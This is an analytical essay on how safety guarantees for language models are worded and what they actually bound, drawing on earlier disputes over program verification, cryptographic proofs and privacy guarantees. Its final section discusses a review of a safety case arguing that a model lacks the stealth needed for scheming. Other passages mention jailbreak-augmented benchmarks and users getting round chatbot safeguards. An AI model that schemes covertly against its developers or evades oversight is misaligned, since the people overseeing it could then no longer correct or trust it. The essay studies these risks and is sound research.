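A guarantee can avoid the gap between an optimal policy and a real program by testing the real program. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called HC-RLHF. The method trains one model to score helpfulness and another to score harmfulness, using separate human preference labels for each. It then splits the prompts into two parts. It uses the first to train a language model to be helpful while keeping a pessimistic estimate of the average harm score, or cost,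 below a threshold, and the second to test whether the trained model is safe.

The test generates m responses, scores them with the cost model and computes an upper confidence bound on the average cost,

average + t · (standard deviation) / √m,

where t comes from Student's t-distribution and depends on the chosen confidence level. If the bound is at most the threshold, HC-RLHF returns the trained model. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

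Suppose the threshold is 0, the confidence level is 95% and 1,000 responses have a standard deviation of 1.5. If their average cost is −0.10, the upper bound is about −0.02 and the model passes. If the average is −0.05, the upper bound is about 0.03 and the model fails, even though the average is below the threshold. The guarantee does not depend on how well the training step worked, because a badly trained model should fail the test. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that the t-test is exact only if the sample average is normally distributed, and they also offer a version based on Hoeffding's inequality.

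Their abstract describes a proof that the method won't return "an unsafe solution" with more than a chosen probability. A solution here is a whole trained model, and it is unsafe if its average learned cost is above the threshold. A setting of 5% therefore limits the chance that the procedure returns an unsafe model, but does not limit unsafe responses to 5%.

A model can have a low average cost and still produce some severe failures. If 99% of responses cost −1 and 1% cost 50, the average is −0.49 and the model is safe by this definition. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* calls this kind of problem *safety compensation*. InferenceGuard's theory is stricter here because it sets a budget for each response, although its program doesn't always stay within that budget.

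The threshold also needs a fixed zero. Chittepu and colleagues train the cost model only to predict which of two responses a rater finds more harmful. That prediction depends only on the difference between the two costs, so a model whose costs were all 5 lower would fit the data equally well, but far more language models would pass the safety test. Safe RLHF, the earlier method they build on, adds training terms that push the costs of harmful responses up and those of harmless responses down, which helps fix the zero. HC-RLHF leaves those terms out, so unless another step fixes the zero, an average cost below zero has no definite meaning in terms of harm.

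### Certifying a guardrail's score

A *guardrail model* classifies text as safe or unsafe. In *C-SafeGen*, Kang, Chen and Li (2026) use one both to control generation and to certify the result. They promise "Certified Safe LLM Generation" in their subtitle and call rigorous guarantees crucial for "certifiable compliance with regulatory standards" in their abstract. They define a response's safety risk as one minus the guardrail's probability that the response is safe.

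The algorithm divides a response into claims, which usually end at a period or a line break. After each claim, the guardrail checks the text so far. If "safe" does not outscore every other category by a chosen margin, the algorithm deletes the latest claim and the model writes a new one. If the algorithm gets stuck, it perturbs the model's internal memory of the text to produce more varied attempts.

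Kang and colleagues certify the algorithm by running it on a set of calibration prompts, averaging the guardrail's risk scores and adding a margin for sampling error. With 500 prompts, an average risk of 5% and a confidence level of 95%, their formula gives an upper bound of about 7.5%.

This theorem is worded as if the bound held with high probability for the risk of an individual response, but the proof supports only a bound on the average risk. If 10% of responses have a risk of 50% and the rest have none, the average is 5%, which is within the 7.5% bound, but the risky responses are well above it.

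The bound has an advantage over InferenceGuard's theorem because it comes from a finite number of outputs of the actual program. The statistics would work equally well if people rated the 500 calibration responses and their ratings replaced the guardrail's scores. The bound would then limit the average harm those people see, whereas with the guardrail's scores it limits only what the guardrail detects. If the guardrail assigns a 1% risk to a certain kind of harmful response, a program that produces only such responses could still receive a 2% certificate.

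Another theorem in the paper, a sampler guarantee, states that without the perturbation step, the algorithm's output distribution equals the base model's distribution restricted to responses that the guardrail accepts. The theorem assumes that an unacceptable claim makes the whole response unacceptable, however the text continues.

A small example contradicts the theorem. Suppose a response has two claims, and the base model opens with a careful claim half the time and a reckless one half the time. The guardrail accepts both openings. After a careful opening it accepts any second claim, but after a reckless one it accepts only one in ten. In the restricted distribution, careful openings therefore have a weight of 0.5 and reckless ones 0.05, so 9.1% of responses open recklessly. The algorithm keeps the first claim and rewrites only the second until the guardrail accepts it, so 50% of its responses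 still open recklessly.

The backtracking method of Rohatgi and colleagues avoids this error because it can also delete text that looked acceptable earlier. In C-SafeGen, every finished response still passes the guardrail, but the difference matters if the guardrail misses some harm. Suppose half of the accepted responses with reckless openings are harmful and none of the others are. Then 4.5% of responses are harmful under the restricted distribution and 25% under the algorithm, so better sampling would reduce the harm.

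Kang and colleagues tested the method on AdvBench and JailbreakBench, two sets of harmful requests, with added text designed to break the model's safety training. In one experiment, they certified several settings for a maximum risk of 10%, and the measured risk stayed below that limit for all of them. These results support the statistical part of the certificate. But the guardrail that controlled generation also measured the risk, so the results don't show how much harm it missed.

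An appendix states that the certificate depends heavily on the quality and coverage of external classifiers, which may be incomplete or biased, and that new kinds of user queries or attacks could make it unreliable. This is a clearer admission than anything in the 2025 paper on InferenceGuard, but readers who read only the abstract will not learn that a classifier defines "safety risk".

### Nine papers compared

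The nine papers in the table are hand-picked, so they can show how wording varies but not how common any kind of wording is. Three promise safety in their titles, and the other six prove results about samplers, divergence from a reference model, or rewards that may be wrong.

| Paper | Characteristic wording | What the theorem bounds | Treatment of true and proxy scores | What the tests use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
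| Ji and colleagues (InferenceGuard) | "Almost surely safe" | Total learned cost of every response, for an optimal policy | Not separated | The same cost model |
| Kang and colleagues (C-SafeGen) | "Certified safe" | Average risk score from a guardrail | Not separated in the theorems; an appendix warns of biased classifiers | The same guardrail |
| Chittepu and colleagues (HC-RLHF) | "High-confidence safety constraints" | Chance of returning a model whose average learned cost is too high | Separated for helpfulness; the learned cost defines safety | The same cost model, in the built-in safety test |
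| Faria and Smith (QAlign) | "Optimal aligned distribution" | Convergence to the tilted distribution | Imperfect rewards discussed; the theorem uses only the proxy | Accuracy on test questions |
| Geuter and colleagues (Guided Speculative Inference) | "Efficient test-time alignment" | KL divergence from the tilted distribution | Separated, with a "golden" reward for the true one | Accuracy on reasoning problems |
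| He and colleagues (Anchored Decoding) | "Safe" and "risky" models | Divergence from the safe model | No reward; the safe model has to be free of protected text | Copying from novels |
| Zhang and colleagues (Rényi penalties) | Preventing catastrophic Goodhart "in the reward model" | Rise in the average of a given reward | Separated in the experiments | A stronger reward model |
| Huang and colleagues (InferenceTimePessimism) | "Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?" | Regret in true reward, given coverage and the proxy's average error | Separated throughout | Accuracy on math problems |
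| Dandapanthula and colleagues (envelope sampling) | "How to post-train on a surrogate" | Regret in true reward, given coverage and the remaining error | Separated throughout | Known answers and AI graders |

The three papers that promise safety all check their results using the score that defines it. The papers on math and reasoning use known answers instead, partly because a math problem has an answer key and a request for medical advice usually doesn't. Still, the safety papers could easily have added a second guardrail that played no part in generation, and even a small set of human ratings would give some idea of how often the first guardrail is wrong. Anchored Decoding's comparison with the text of novels shows that a test of harm can be independent of the method's own scores.

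The phrase "optimal aligned distribution" needs the most explanation. Faria and Smith use it for the tilted distribution, which is optimal only for the given reward and tilt strength. With the backwards proxy at β = 4, most answers from this distribution are bad, but a reader who takes the phrase in its ordinary sense would expect most to be good. The convergence theorem is correct, and specialists in reinforcement learning from human feedback are used to this vocabulary.

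Huang and colleagues' regret bound and Dandapanthula and colleagues' bound both make the dependence on the reward hard to overlook, because calculating either one requires a value for the proxy's error. When a theorem treats the proxy as the definition of the goal, the formula has no term for that error, so readers may not think to ask how good the proxy is.

### Narrower claims

Some papers use strong words in the title and then name exactly what they bound. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*, study how far best-of-n moves from the base model. Other researchers had used

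log n − (n−1)/n

as the exact KL divergence. Beirami and colleagues prove that it is only an upper bound. For best-of-4 with the backwards proxy in the two-answer case, the formula gives 0.64, while the actual divergence is about 0.07. The word "guarantees" could suggest something about good behavior, but the abstract makes clear that the quantity is a KL divergence. In this example best-of-4 also raises the rate of bad answers from 3% to 11.5%, which doesn't conflict with the theorem at all.

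The title of *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, by Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, refers to harm, but the abstract describes the narrower task of estimating a bound on the probability of violating "a given safety specification" in a particular context. "Given" means that the specification comes from outside the method. The paper presents a guarantee that would apply in every context as a long-term goal.

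*Safety Game* is cautious instead about how mature its method is. The method chooses between safe but uninformative answers and more helpful but risky ones by solving a two-player game while the model is running. The abstract calls this a "proof of concept" and concludes that the results demonstrate feasibility. But it also says the game's solution captures the "optimal balance" between safety and helpfulness. That balance is optimal only for the values that the designers assign to the outcomes, and calling the method a proof of concept doesn't clarify what its score measures.

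In Anchored Decoding, He and colleagues are more specific about what their score measures, because they apply the word "safe" to copyright and state the premise behind that usage. Zhang and colleagues limit their claim about catastrophic Goodhart with the phrase "in the reward model".

### Evidence about overclaiming

Researchers have raised the same concern about *certified robustness*, a proof that small changes to an input, up to a stated size, cannot change a classifier's answer. Cullen, Montague and colleagues, in *Position*, argue that such certificates do not yet imply that a model is secure. They warn that users' expectations of "guaranteed" robustness can create security risks, and that practitioners lack clear criteria for evaluating certification schemes. A user who believes a system is certified may drop other protections, so a misleading description can do harm even if the theorem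 is correct.

*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) examines methods that are supposed to keep a model safe after someone else changes its weights. Several case studies show that evaluations of these methods can easily make the safeguards seem more durable than they are. The paper recommends limiting claims to well-defined threat models that researchers have examined rigorously. A threat model is a set of explicit assumptions about what an attacker can do.

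A position paper and a set of case studies can show how a claim misleads, but not how often papers make such claims. Lamparth and colleagues came closer to a systematic count in their survey of methods for correcting reward models, but they counted missing measurements, not exaggerated wording. A comparable study of guarantees would need to draw papers from a defined population, such as all the papers at one conference with "provable" or "guarantee" in the abstract, and have several readers independently compare each abstract with the theorem behind it.

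## Earlier disputes over what a proof of correctness shows

Decades before anyone proved theorems about language models, computer scientists were arguing about what it means to prove a program correct. They were debating *program verification*, which means proving mathematically that a program meets a formal specification. Brian Cantwell Smith (1985), in *The Limits of Correctness*, gives an example. A programmer who wants to factor a number C specifies that the program must take C and produce A and B such that A × B = C. The programmer writes a program, proves that it meets the specification and tries it on 14, expecting 2 and 7. The program returns 1 and 14. The proof is valid, but the program returns 1 and C for every input. Ruling out 1 as an answer doesn't fully fix the specification, because −1 and −14 still satisfy it.

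Smith wanted computer scientists to say that a proof about a program establishes "relative consistency", because it shows only that two formal descriptions, the program and the specification, agree. He thought calling this "correctness" was "somewhere between misleading and immoral". A sampler guarantee is the same kind of result, since it compares one mathematical object with another.

### The model and the world

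Smith's larger worry was accidental nuclear war. On October 5, 1960, an American early-warning station in Thule, Greenland, reported a large Soviet missile attack after its radar picked up the rising moon. The people who met to assess the threat doubted the report, partly because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York.

Nobody had proved the warning system correct, but Smith argued that a proof would not have helped. Designers write a specification in terms of a simplified model of the world, so if they had left the moon out of the model, they would have left it out of the specification too. The program has to fit the model, which in turn has to fit the world. Proofs concern only the first fit, and so do simulations, because a simulation runs inside the same model. Smith wrote that nobody had a theory of how models fit the world, and that it was unclear whether such a theory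 could be formal.

A specification can be too loose and too strict at once. In another of Smith's examples, a buyer orders a refrigerator that keeps its contents between 3 and 6 degrees Celsius, uses at most 200 watts and holds half a cubic meter. A refrigerator that flings objects across the room when someone opens the door could meet this specification, while a perfectly good one would fail it when unplugged. Rewards also err in both ways, overrating some bad responses and underrating some good ones.

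Smith put more trust in experience. People accept most programs because the programs have worked reliably for a long time in their intended setting, where some failures could be tolerated. Missile defense allows no such trial. Smith didn't think giving a person the same few seconds to decide would solve the problem, because people also reason from partial models, and nobody can guarantee that such reasoning is correct. He therefore suggested that treaty negotiators look for ways to slow weapons systems down.

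### Who has to believe the proof

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, had attacked verification six years earlier on different grounds. They argued that mathematicians believe a theorem because colleagues have read the proof, restated it, generalized it and used it, not because of a long chain of formal steps. Errors can survive even this scrutiny, as when Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-color conjecture stood for eleven years before Percy Heawood found a fatal flaw. Program verifications were too long and dull for anyone to read, so De Millo and colleagues expected that nobody would have good reason to believe them.

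They imagined a programmer who gives an automatic verifier 300 lines of code and gets back a 20,000-line verification with the message "VERIFIED". The programmer now knows that the program is formally correct, but not how "reliable, dependable, trustworthy, safe" it is, or what happens outside its working limits. They also feared that such a message would lead designers to remove safety margins. Their example was Euclid, a programming language designed for verification. Its designers made no special provision for handling run-time errors because they expected users to verify every program.

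Two of their objections apply directly to rewards. First, requirements start out informal, so somebody has to turn them into a formal specification, and no formal proof can cover that step. Second, agreement between a program and its specification is weaker evidence when developers have repeatedly adjusted each to fit the other. A safety method that uses the same classifier to steer a model and to grade it has a similar weakness.

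Their doubts about the proofs themselves have held up less well. In a note on his 1979 *Letter to the Editor*, Lamport says the paper made excellent observations, but he objects that it framed the debate as a choice between sensible engineering without verification and an unrealistic kind of verification that only the most naive supporters wanted. He concedes that there were quite a few such supporters.

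The argument resumed in 2010, when Moshe Vardi, the editor of the journal that had published the paper, called it "misguided". In the letters that followed, printed as *Too Much Debate?* (2010), De Millo and Lipton stood by their predictions that human-written proofs of real systems would not work and that formally specifying real systems would remain impossibly difficult. They asked where the formal specification for Windows 7 was. Vardi cited major computing awards for work on formal verification, including two Turing Awards.

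The prediction about specifications looks stronger than the one about proofs. A computer can check a proof that no person would finish reading, which removes much of the need for the social process that De Millo and colleagues described. But people still have to read, argue and change their minds about whether the specification is the right one, because a computer cannot check that.

### Fetzer and the verification researchers

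In *Program verification*, the philosopher James Fetzer (1988) argued that people can prove things about an algorithm because it is a logical structure, but that a running program is part of a physical process. He concluded that verification could not, even in theory, be a "completely reliable method for guaranteeing program performance".

In *Editorial Process Verification*, ten verification researchers (Ardis, Basili and colleagues, 1989) called Fetzer's article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous". They accused him of inventing a straw man, since many papers in the field had carefully stated the limits of proof and he had cited no one who promised an absolute guarantee about hardware. Fetzer replied that Tony Hoare, a founder of the field, had published the position he was attacking. He also denied having called verification useless, and said he meant that nobody should pursue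 it in the false belief that it can guarantee performance.

In *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989), Barwise quoted Hoare as writing that people could in principle work out all the consequences of executing a program from its text by deduction alone. The mathematician Richard Dudley pointed out that the quotation omitted the phrase "in any given environment", which makes the claim conditional. Barwise replied that the phrase didn't settle the matter, because "environment" could mean either a physical computer or a mathematical model of one.

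Barwise called the confusion of a model with the thing it models the "Fallacy of Identification". He didn't think it doomed verification, which he saw as a branch of applied mathematics like any other. Three verification researchers, Bevier, Smith and Young, had made a related argument. They accepted that a physical logic gate doesn't always behave like its mathematical counterpart, but considered the gap small enough to ignore and said that denying any connection between the two would make physical science impossible. John Dobson and Brian Randell, asked by the journal for an overview, criticized both sides and thought that supporters of verification had oversold it.

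Barwise thought the bigger problem was whether the algorithm suits the people and surroundings it has to deal with. Many bugs in finished programs arise because designers failed to anticipate a situation or a use. Predicting what users will do requires modeling their beliefs, desires and abilities, which he considered far harder than modeling a computer or the solar system.

For a language model, Fetzer's gap is between the sampler in the theorem and the code that runs on a chip, and ordinary tests can find many of the differences. Barwise's gap, between the proxy reward and the true reward, is the one that matters when the reward is misspecified, although Fetzer's objection is broader.

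Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, briefly refutes the claim that program verification is impossible. Verifying a program means comparing it with a specification, and every program provably meets a specification that is always true. The refutation works, but it also shows how little a proof can establish when nobody examines the specification.

### The VIPER microprocessor

With the VIPER microprocessor, the meaning of "proved" became a commercial and legal question. The Royal Signals and Radar Establishment, a UK Ministry of Defence laboratory, designed VIPER for uses such as aircraft, reactor control and medical instruments. Cullyer explains in *Hardware integrity* that manufacturers documented commercial chips imprecisely and changed their designs over the years. The laboratory wanted simple chips that "can be proved to be functionally correct". In April 1988 a minister told Parliament that he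 expected VIPER in critical defense equipment from the early 1990s (Hansard, 1988).

The designers described the chip at several levels, from the instructions it carries out down to its logic gates. A complete proof would have shown that each level correctly implements the one above it. Researchers used proof software to prove this for some of the levels, but they never finished the proof. Even a complete proof would have stopped at the description of the gates, so it would not have shown that a factory had made the chip as described.

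Avra Cohn of Cambridge University, who worked on the proofs, uses VIPER to discuss the scope and limits of formal proof in *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification*. In a technical report on the second level of the design, she also warns against careless use of the word "verification". The title of her first report, "A Proof of Correctness of the Viper Microprocessor: The First Level", can still mislead when people shorten it, because without the last three words it seems to describe a finished proof. Another team put "Partial Verification" in the title of a 1990 report, which is harder to misread. MacKenzie cites both reports in *The fangs of the VIPER* (1991).

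Charter Technologies, which had licensed VIPER technology, sued the ministry in 1991, alleging that it had misrepresented how far the design had been proved correct. The ministry contested the claim. Charter went into liquidation before a court could hear the case, so no judge ruled on what counts as a proof. In June 1991, a member of Parliament asked about the ministry's dealings with Charter and the consequences of its announcements about VIPER's reliability. The minister replied that there was nothing to add (Hansard 1991).

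### "Provable security" in cryptography

Cryptographers have had a similar argument. Their typical proof is a *reduction*, which shows that anyone who could break a system could use the same attack to solve a mathematical problem that experts believe is hard, such as factoring very large numbers. The system is therefore secure if the problem really is hard and the formal definition of "breaking" covers what attackers do.

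Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes argued in *Another Look at "Provable Security"* (2007) that security proofs often guarantee less than the name suggests. One of their examples was OAEP, a way of preparing messages for encryption that Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway published in 1994 with a proof of security. Many people thought the proof covered a strong kind of attack, in which the attacker can have other messages decrypted, but Victor Shoup showed in 2001 that it didn't. Other researchers soon proved that OAEP was secure against such attacks when combined with RSA, the encryption system people mainly used it with.

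Koblitz and Menezes also criticized reductions that are too inefficient to be informative. Suppose the hard problem takes 2⁸⁰ steps, and the reduction turns any attack into a solution that takes 2⁶⁰ times as long as the attack. The theorem then rules out only attacks of fewer than 2²⁰ steps, or about a million, which an ordinary computer can finish almost instantly. The bound is true but useless, like a total variation bound greater than 1. A definition of security can also leave out a class of attacks, such as measuring how long a device takes to decrypt a message. Koblitz and Menezes preferred the term security "arguments" to proofs.

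Oded Goldreich, in *On Post-Modern Cryptography* (2006), rejected the critique as philosophically flawed and said it misunderstood what theoretical research in the field had been doing. Ivan Damgård (2007) was more conciliatory. He thought theorists and practitioners both tended to misunderstand what security proofs mean in practice and should think about it more deliberately.

Goldreich's side has a good point that a reduction makes its assumption explicit. Many systems rely on the same few hard problems, so researchers everywhere can attack them and report what they find. Reward models get much less of this scrutiny. Each new one is a new assumption, and often only its developers test it before a system depends on it.

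### Guaranteed safe AI

The same questions arise again with a recent proposal for advanced AI. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) want developers to give AI systems quantitative safety guarantees, using three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* then proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or bounds the probability that it fails to. They argue that testing alone isn't enough, because users got around ChatGPT's safety measures within a day of its release, despite months of testing.

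The proposal makes Smith's distinction explicit. The guarantee holds "with respect to the world model", and a separate condition, which the verifier doesn't establish, requires that model to cover every future effect that matters for safety. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to write a specification that closely matches what people intend.

In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds objects that the proposal only moves the problem, because somebody now has to show that the world model matches the world. He would prefer to spend that effort asking directly what could go wrong. He does not oppose formal methods, and he maintained a software testing library that about a million developers use.

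Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* replies to him and to another critic, Andrew Dickson. Dickson gives the example of the lander that carried the Perseverance rover to Mars, whose engineers had a formal guarantee that the onboard software would run as designed, but not that the landing would succeed. He also expects AI to help more with proofs than with models and specifications, where he sees many of the greatest difficulties.

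Ammann answers that a world model doesn't have to be exact if it errs on the safe side. It might predict only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, not its exact value. Such a model is a *sound overapproximation*, which allows for everything that could happen and perhaps for some things that couldn't. To show that a virus can't infect people, for instance, she would check whether any of its proteins could help it enter a human cell, rather than simulate a human body. She accepts that this test would also rule out some useful gene therapies. After deployment, a monitor would compare the model's predictions with what happens and switch to a more cautious backup if they diverged.

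This is a good reply to the demand for exactness, but somebody still has to establish that the world model is sound. Suppose a proof limits the probability of harm to 1% if the world model is sound, and experts estimate a 5% chance that it isn't. The overall limit is then about 6%, most of which comes from the experts' estimate.

In a comment on Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds called monitoring an excellent idea but said it would be pointless if people really believed they had a guarantee. He also dismissed the program as "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. Another commenter thought this unfair because the proposal was less than a year old. The remark about monitoring is a fair criticism of the word "guaranteed", but not of the engineering. The guarantee depends on the world model, and a monitor is one way to notice when the model is wrong.

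Critics and supporters sometimes have different theorems in mind. Hatfield-Dodds criticizes an earlier paper by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro for requiring DNA synthesis machines to verify that the DNA they make is safe for humans, which he considers far beyond present biology. Omohundro replied under Ammann's post that they had meant a simpler machine, one that provably makes only sequences on an approved list, which a biosafety board might draw up. Such a proof would be valuable, but the safety of the listed sequences would depend on the board.

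Ammann does not recommend the approach for chatbots, because natural language is too open a domain for a formal safety specification. Designers use learned rewards for text largely for the same reason. Nobody knows how to write a formula for a helpful or harmless answer, so designers train a model to recognize such answers.

### Proof, specification or wording

Few of these disputes turned on a mistake inside a proof.

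| Case | What a proof established, or would establish | What people inferred or might infer | Where the fault lay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith's factoring program | A × B = C for every input | The program finds useful factors | Specification |
| Early-warning system at Thule | Nothing, since nobody attempted one | Radar echoes of this kind mean missiles | Model behind the system |
| Programs in the Fetzer dispute | The program meets its specification | The physical machine will behave as intended | Wording |
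| VIPER | Some levels of the design agree | The whole chip is correct | Incomplete proof, and the wording of claims about it |
| OAEP | A weaker kind of security | Security against a stronger attack | Proof, which others repaired for RSA |
| Perseverance lander | The software runs as designed | The landing will succeed | Wording, if anyone draws this inference |
| DNA machine with an approved list | The machine makes only listed sequences | Everything it makes is safe | Specification, if the list contains a dangerous sequence |

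Experts could find and repair the gap in the OAEP proof by reading it closely, but closer reading of the factoring proof would not have revealed the error, which was in what the programmer had asked for. Similarly, closer reading of a proof that a sampler is exact would not reveal that the reward is wrong.

### Where the comparison with rewards breaks down

In most of these cases people wrote the specification by hand, whereas a reward is often a model trained on data, so its developers can estimate its error. For a language model, they can sample as many responses as the budget allows, ask people to rate them and compare the ratings with the proxy reward. The designers of the early-warning system had no collection of possible surprises that they could sample at random to see how often their model failed.

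Suppose the true reward lies between 0 and 1, and careful raters score 1,000 independent responses from a finished system. If their ratings are right on average, Hoeffding's inequality puts the system's average true reward within 0.043 of the average rating, with 95% confidence. A sampler guarantee can let the designer reuse these ratings after switching to a faster sampler. If both samplers are within a total variation distance of 0.01 of the same target, the average true reward on the same kinds of prompts can change by at most 0.02, so the old ratings still give a good estimate for the new system. The ratings don't carry over in this way if the designer changes the reward or the tilt strength, because that changes the target.

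In other ways, a learned reward is worse than a handwritten specification. Anyone who reads "A × B = C" might notice that 1 and 14 satisfy it, but nobody can find the responses that a reward model scores too highly by reading its billions of parameters. A tilted distribution also makes a response more common because its reward is too high, whereas a radar system that mistakes the moon for missiles doesn't make the moon rise more often. An error rate that a designer measures before optimization can therefore be far too low afterward.

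## How to report a guarantee so that readers understand its scope

Medical researchers have run experiments on how the wording of a result changes what readers believe. They study *spin*, reporting that makes a treatment seem more beneficial than the results show. *Reporting of primary endpoint and associated spin in randomized myeloma trials* found spin in 25 of 71 trials of treatments for myeloma, a blood cancer. Authors often described nonsignificant findings as "encouraging" or as a "trend toward improvement".

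Boutron, Altman and colleagues (2014) measured the effect of spin on clinicians in *Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results*. They chose published abstracts of cancer trials whose main result was not statistically significant but whose conclusion contained spin, and rewrote them without it. They randomly gave 150 clinicians an original abstract and another 150 a rewritten one. On a scale from 0 to 10, those who read an original rated the treatment 0.71 points more beneficial on average, with a 95% interval from 0.07 to 1.35. They also rated the trial 0.59 points less rigorous, so some may have sensed a problem and still formed a better opinion of the treatment.

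The evidence on doctors is mixed. *Physician characteristics associated with proper assessment of overstated conclusions in research abstracts* describes a 2017 trial in which 567 Japanese primary care doctors read an abstract with or without overstatements. The overstatements did not significantly change how beneficial the doctors thought the treatment was.

Spin in news stories had larger effects. In *three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of spin* in health news, each with 300 participants, people rated how likely a treatment was to help patients, again from 0 to 10. The average rating was 7.5 with spin and 5.8 without for stories about preclinical research, and 7.6 with spin and 5.8 without for stories about early trials in patients.

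### What people think a privacy guarantee covers

Spin exaggerates a result, whereas a sampler guarantee can mislead even when every word about the theorem is true. Research on *differential privacy* is a closer parallel. This technique adds random noise to data or statistics so that the output depends very little on any one person's data. For any possible event, such as an insurer drawing a particular conclusion about someone, the theorem states that

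P(event with the person's data) ≤ exp(ε) · P(event without it) + δ.

This bound limits only how much more likely an event can become. The earlier bound on harmful responses from a tilted distribution does the same, with βR in place of ε.

What the guarantee protects depends on where the noise is added. In the local model, each person's device adds noise before sending anything. In the central model, an organization stores the exact data and adds noise only to what it publishes. A hacker who copies the organization's database gets everyone's exact records, even though the theorem about the published statistics remains true.

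Cummings, Kaptchuk and Redmiles (2021), in *I need a better description*, collected 76 public descriptions of differential privacy and found that most did not distinguish the two models. They wrote six typical descriptions, showed 1,208 people either one of these or none, and asked which leaks were possible. The description stating that people "incur almost no risk" by joining a dataset multiplied the odds of believing that a hacker could not learn their information by 2.58, and that police with a court order could not by 1.86. Both beliefs are false for a typical central system. If 20% of people would otherwise hold the belief about hackers, an odds ratio of 2.58 raises that share to 39%. Calling the method the "gold standard" multiplied the odds of that belief by 1.94.

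Better explanations can help readers understand what a guarantee covers. In *Models Matter*, Smart, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2024) designed a label that lists who might see a person's data, such as hackers, employees and police, and whether the system protects against each. In a survey of 698 people, those who saw the label answered about 1.15 more of five true-or-false questions correctly than those who read the best earlier text. Explaining how the noise works, with or without a metaphor, did not significantly improve their scores. Explaining it with the metaphor did make people feel that they understood more, so asking readers whether an explanation is clear is a poor way to test it. Part of the label's advantage came from covering the same leaks as the questions.

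While designing the label, Smart and colleagues dropped an early version with padlock icons. They note that Google Chrome had moved away from its padlock because some users thought it meant a website was safe, when it meant only that the connection was secure. A reader who takes "exact sampling" to mean that the responses are good makes a similar mistake.

Readers also need a probability explained. In *What Are the Chances?*, Nanayakkara, Smart and colleagues (2023) asked 963 people to imagine a workplace survey that might reveal their negative opinion of their manager. Some participants read how many of 100 possible reports would lead the manager to suspect them if they took part and how many would if they did not. Others saw examples of the reports. On two questions about the risk, people who read the odds got 0.57 more right on average, and those who also saw the odds as a picture got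 0.71 more right.

### Experiments with AI warnings

Comparable experiments on AI safety guarantees are hard to find, and there may be none. The closest experiments test warnings and disclaimers. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) found that disclaimers on AI-generated information did little to reduce readers' trust. Readers' ratings of influence were 3.11 with a banner at the top of the page and 3.12 with no disclaimer. Some readers took a disclaimer as a sign of honesty, and one reported more confidence in the information because the AI seemed aware of its limitations. In *Safety Nudges* (2026), warnings beside a chatbot led users to see its answers as less consistently correct but did not much reduce their overall trust.

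*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) randomly assigned AI experts to read passages that made different arguments, so its design could not isolate the effect of wording.

A simple experiment could test directly whether the wording of a guarantee changes what readers expect. Researchers would describe the same sampler theorem to two groups, calling the method "provably aligned" for one and naming the target distribution for the other, then ask each group how often it expects the method to produce a harmful response. If the effect were as large, relative to the spread of answers, as the one Boutron and colleagues found, a study with about 500 readers would have an 80% chance of detecting it.

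### Checklists and safety cases

Some reporting rules already discourage overclaiming. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, requires authors to complete a checklist for each paper. They must state whether the abstract and introduction match what the paper shows, including how far its results are likely to generalize. They must also confirm that the paper gives each theorem's assumptions and proof, and that it discusses the work's limitations.

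These requirements are sensible, but a paper can meet them and still mislead readers about intent, because the checklist has no separate item for whether what a theorem calls "aligned" or "safe" is what people mean by the word. For example, Faria and Smith could honestly confirm that their claim about the "optimal aligned distribution" matches their theorem.

A *safety case* can make that question explicit. It is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. It breaks one top-level claim into smaller claims, each supported separately, so a critic can attack one step without rejecting the whole argument.

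Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline such an argument for a future AI system that does research inside an AI company. Developers would train it through debates, in which two AI systems argue over an answer and a human judge decides who wins. The safety case needs four claims:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to their best strategies.
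2. Debaters who play this way make mistakes in at most a small share of cases.
3. Continued training keeps the error rate low while the system is in use.
4. The system cannot cause unacceptable outcomes at that error rate.

A reader who is 90% confident in each of the four claims, and treats them as independent, can be only about 66% confident that all four hold. Buhl and colleagues also list the assumptions behind the claims. One, "good human input", is that human judgments reward correct answers reliably enough. It plays the same role as the assumption that a proxy reward matches people's intentions, and because it is named separately, readers can dispute it separately. They add that nobody can yet make a strong case from the sketch.

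### A diagram broader than its text

Breaking a claim into parts doesn't help if the top-level claim is unclear. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examines a safety case that Google DeepMind published for Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Scheming* means covertly pursuing goals that conflict with the developers' intentions. DeepMind argued that a model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled human and an awareness of its own situation to cause severe harm by scheming, and that tests showed Gemini lacked what it would need.

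The main text of the safety case often limits the claim to severe harm "via scheming", and the abstract calls the model "almost certainly incapable" of it. The summary diagram omits both qualifications. Its top-level claim is that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". Someone who saw only the diagram might think the claim covered people misusing the model.

Barrett and colleagues understood the broader wording to be intentional, because DeepMind assumed that human oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. But the broader claim needs evidence beyond the tests, which covered only stealth and situational awareness. The reviewers judged that the stealth tests moderately supported the claim that Gemini lacked top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked such stealth in real use.

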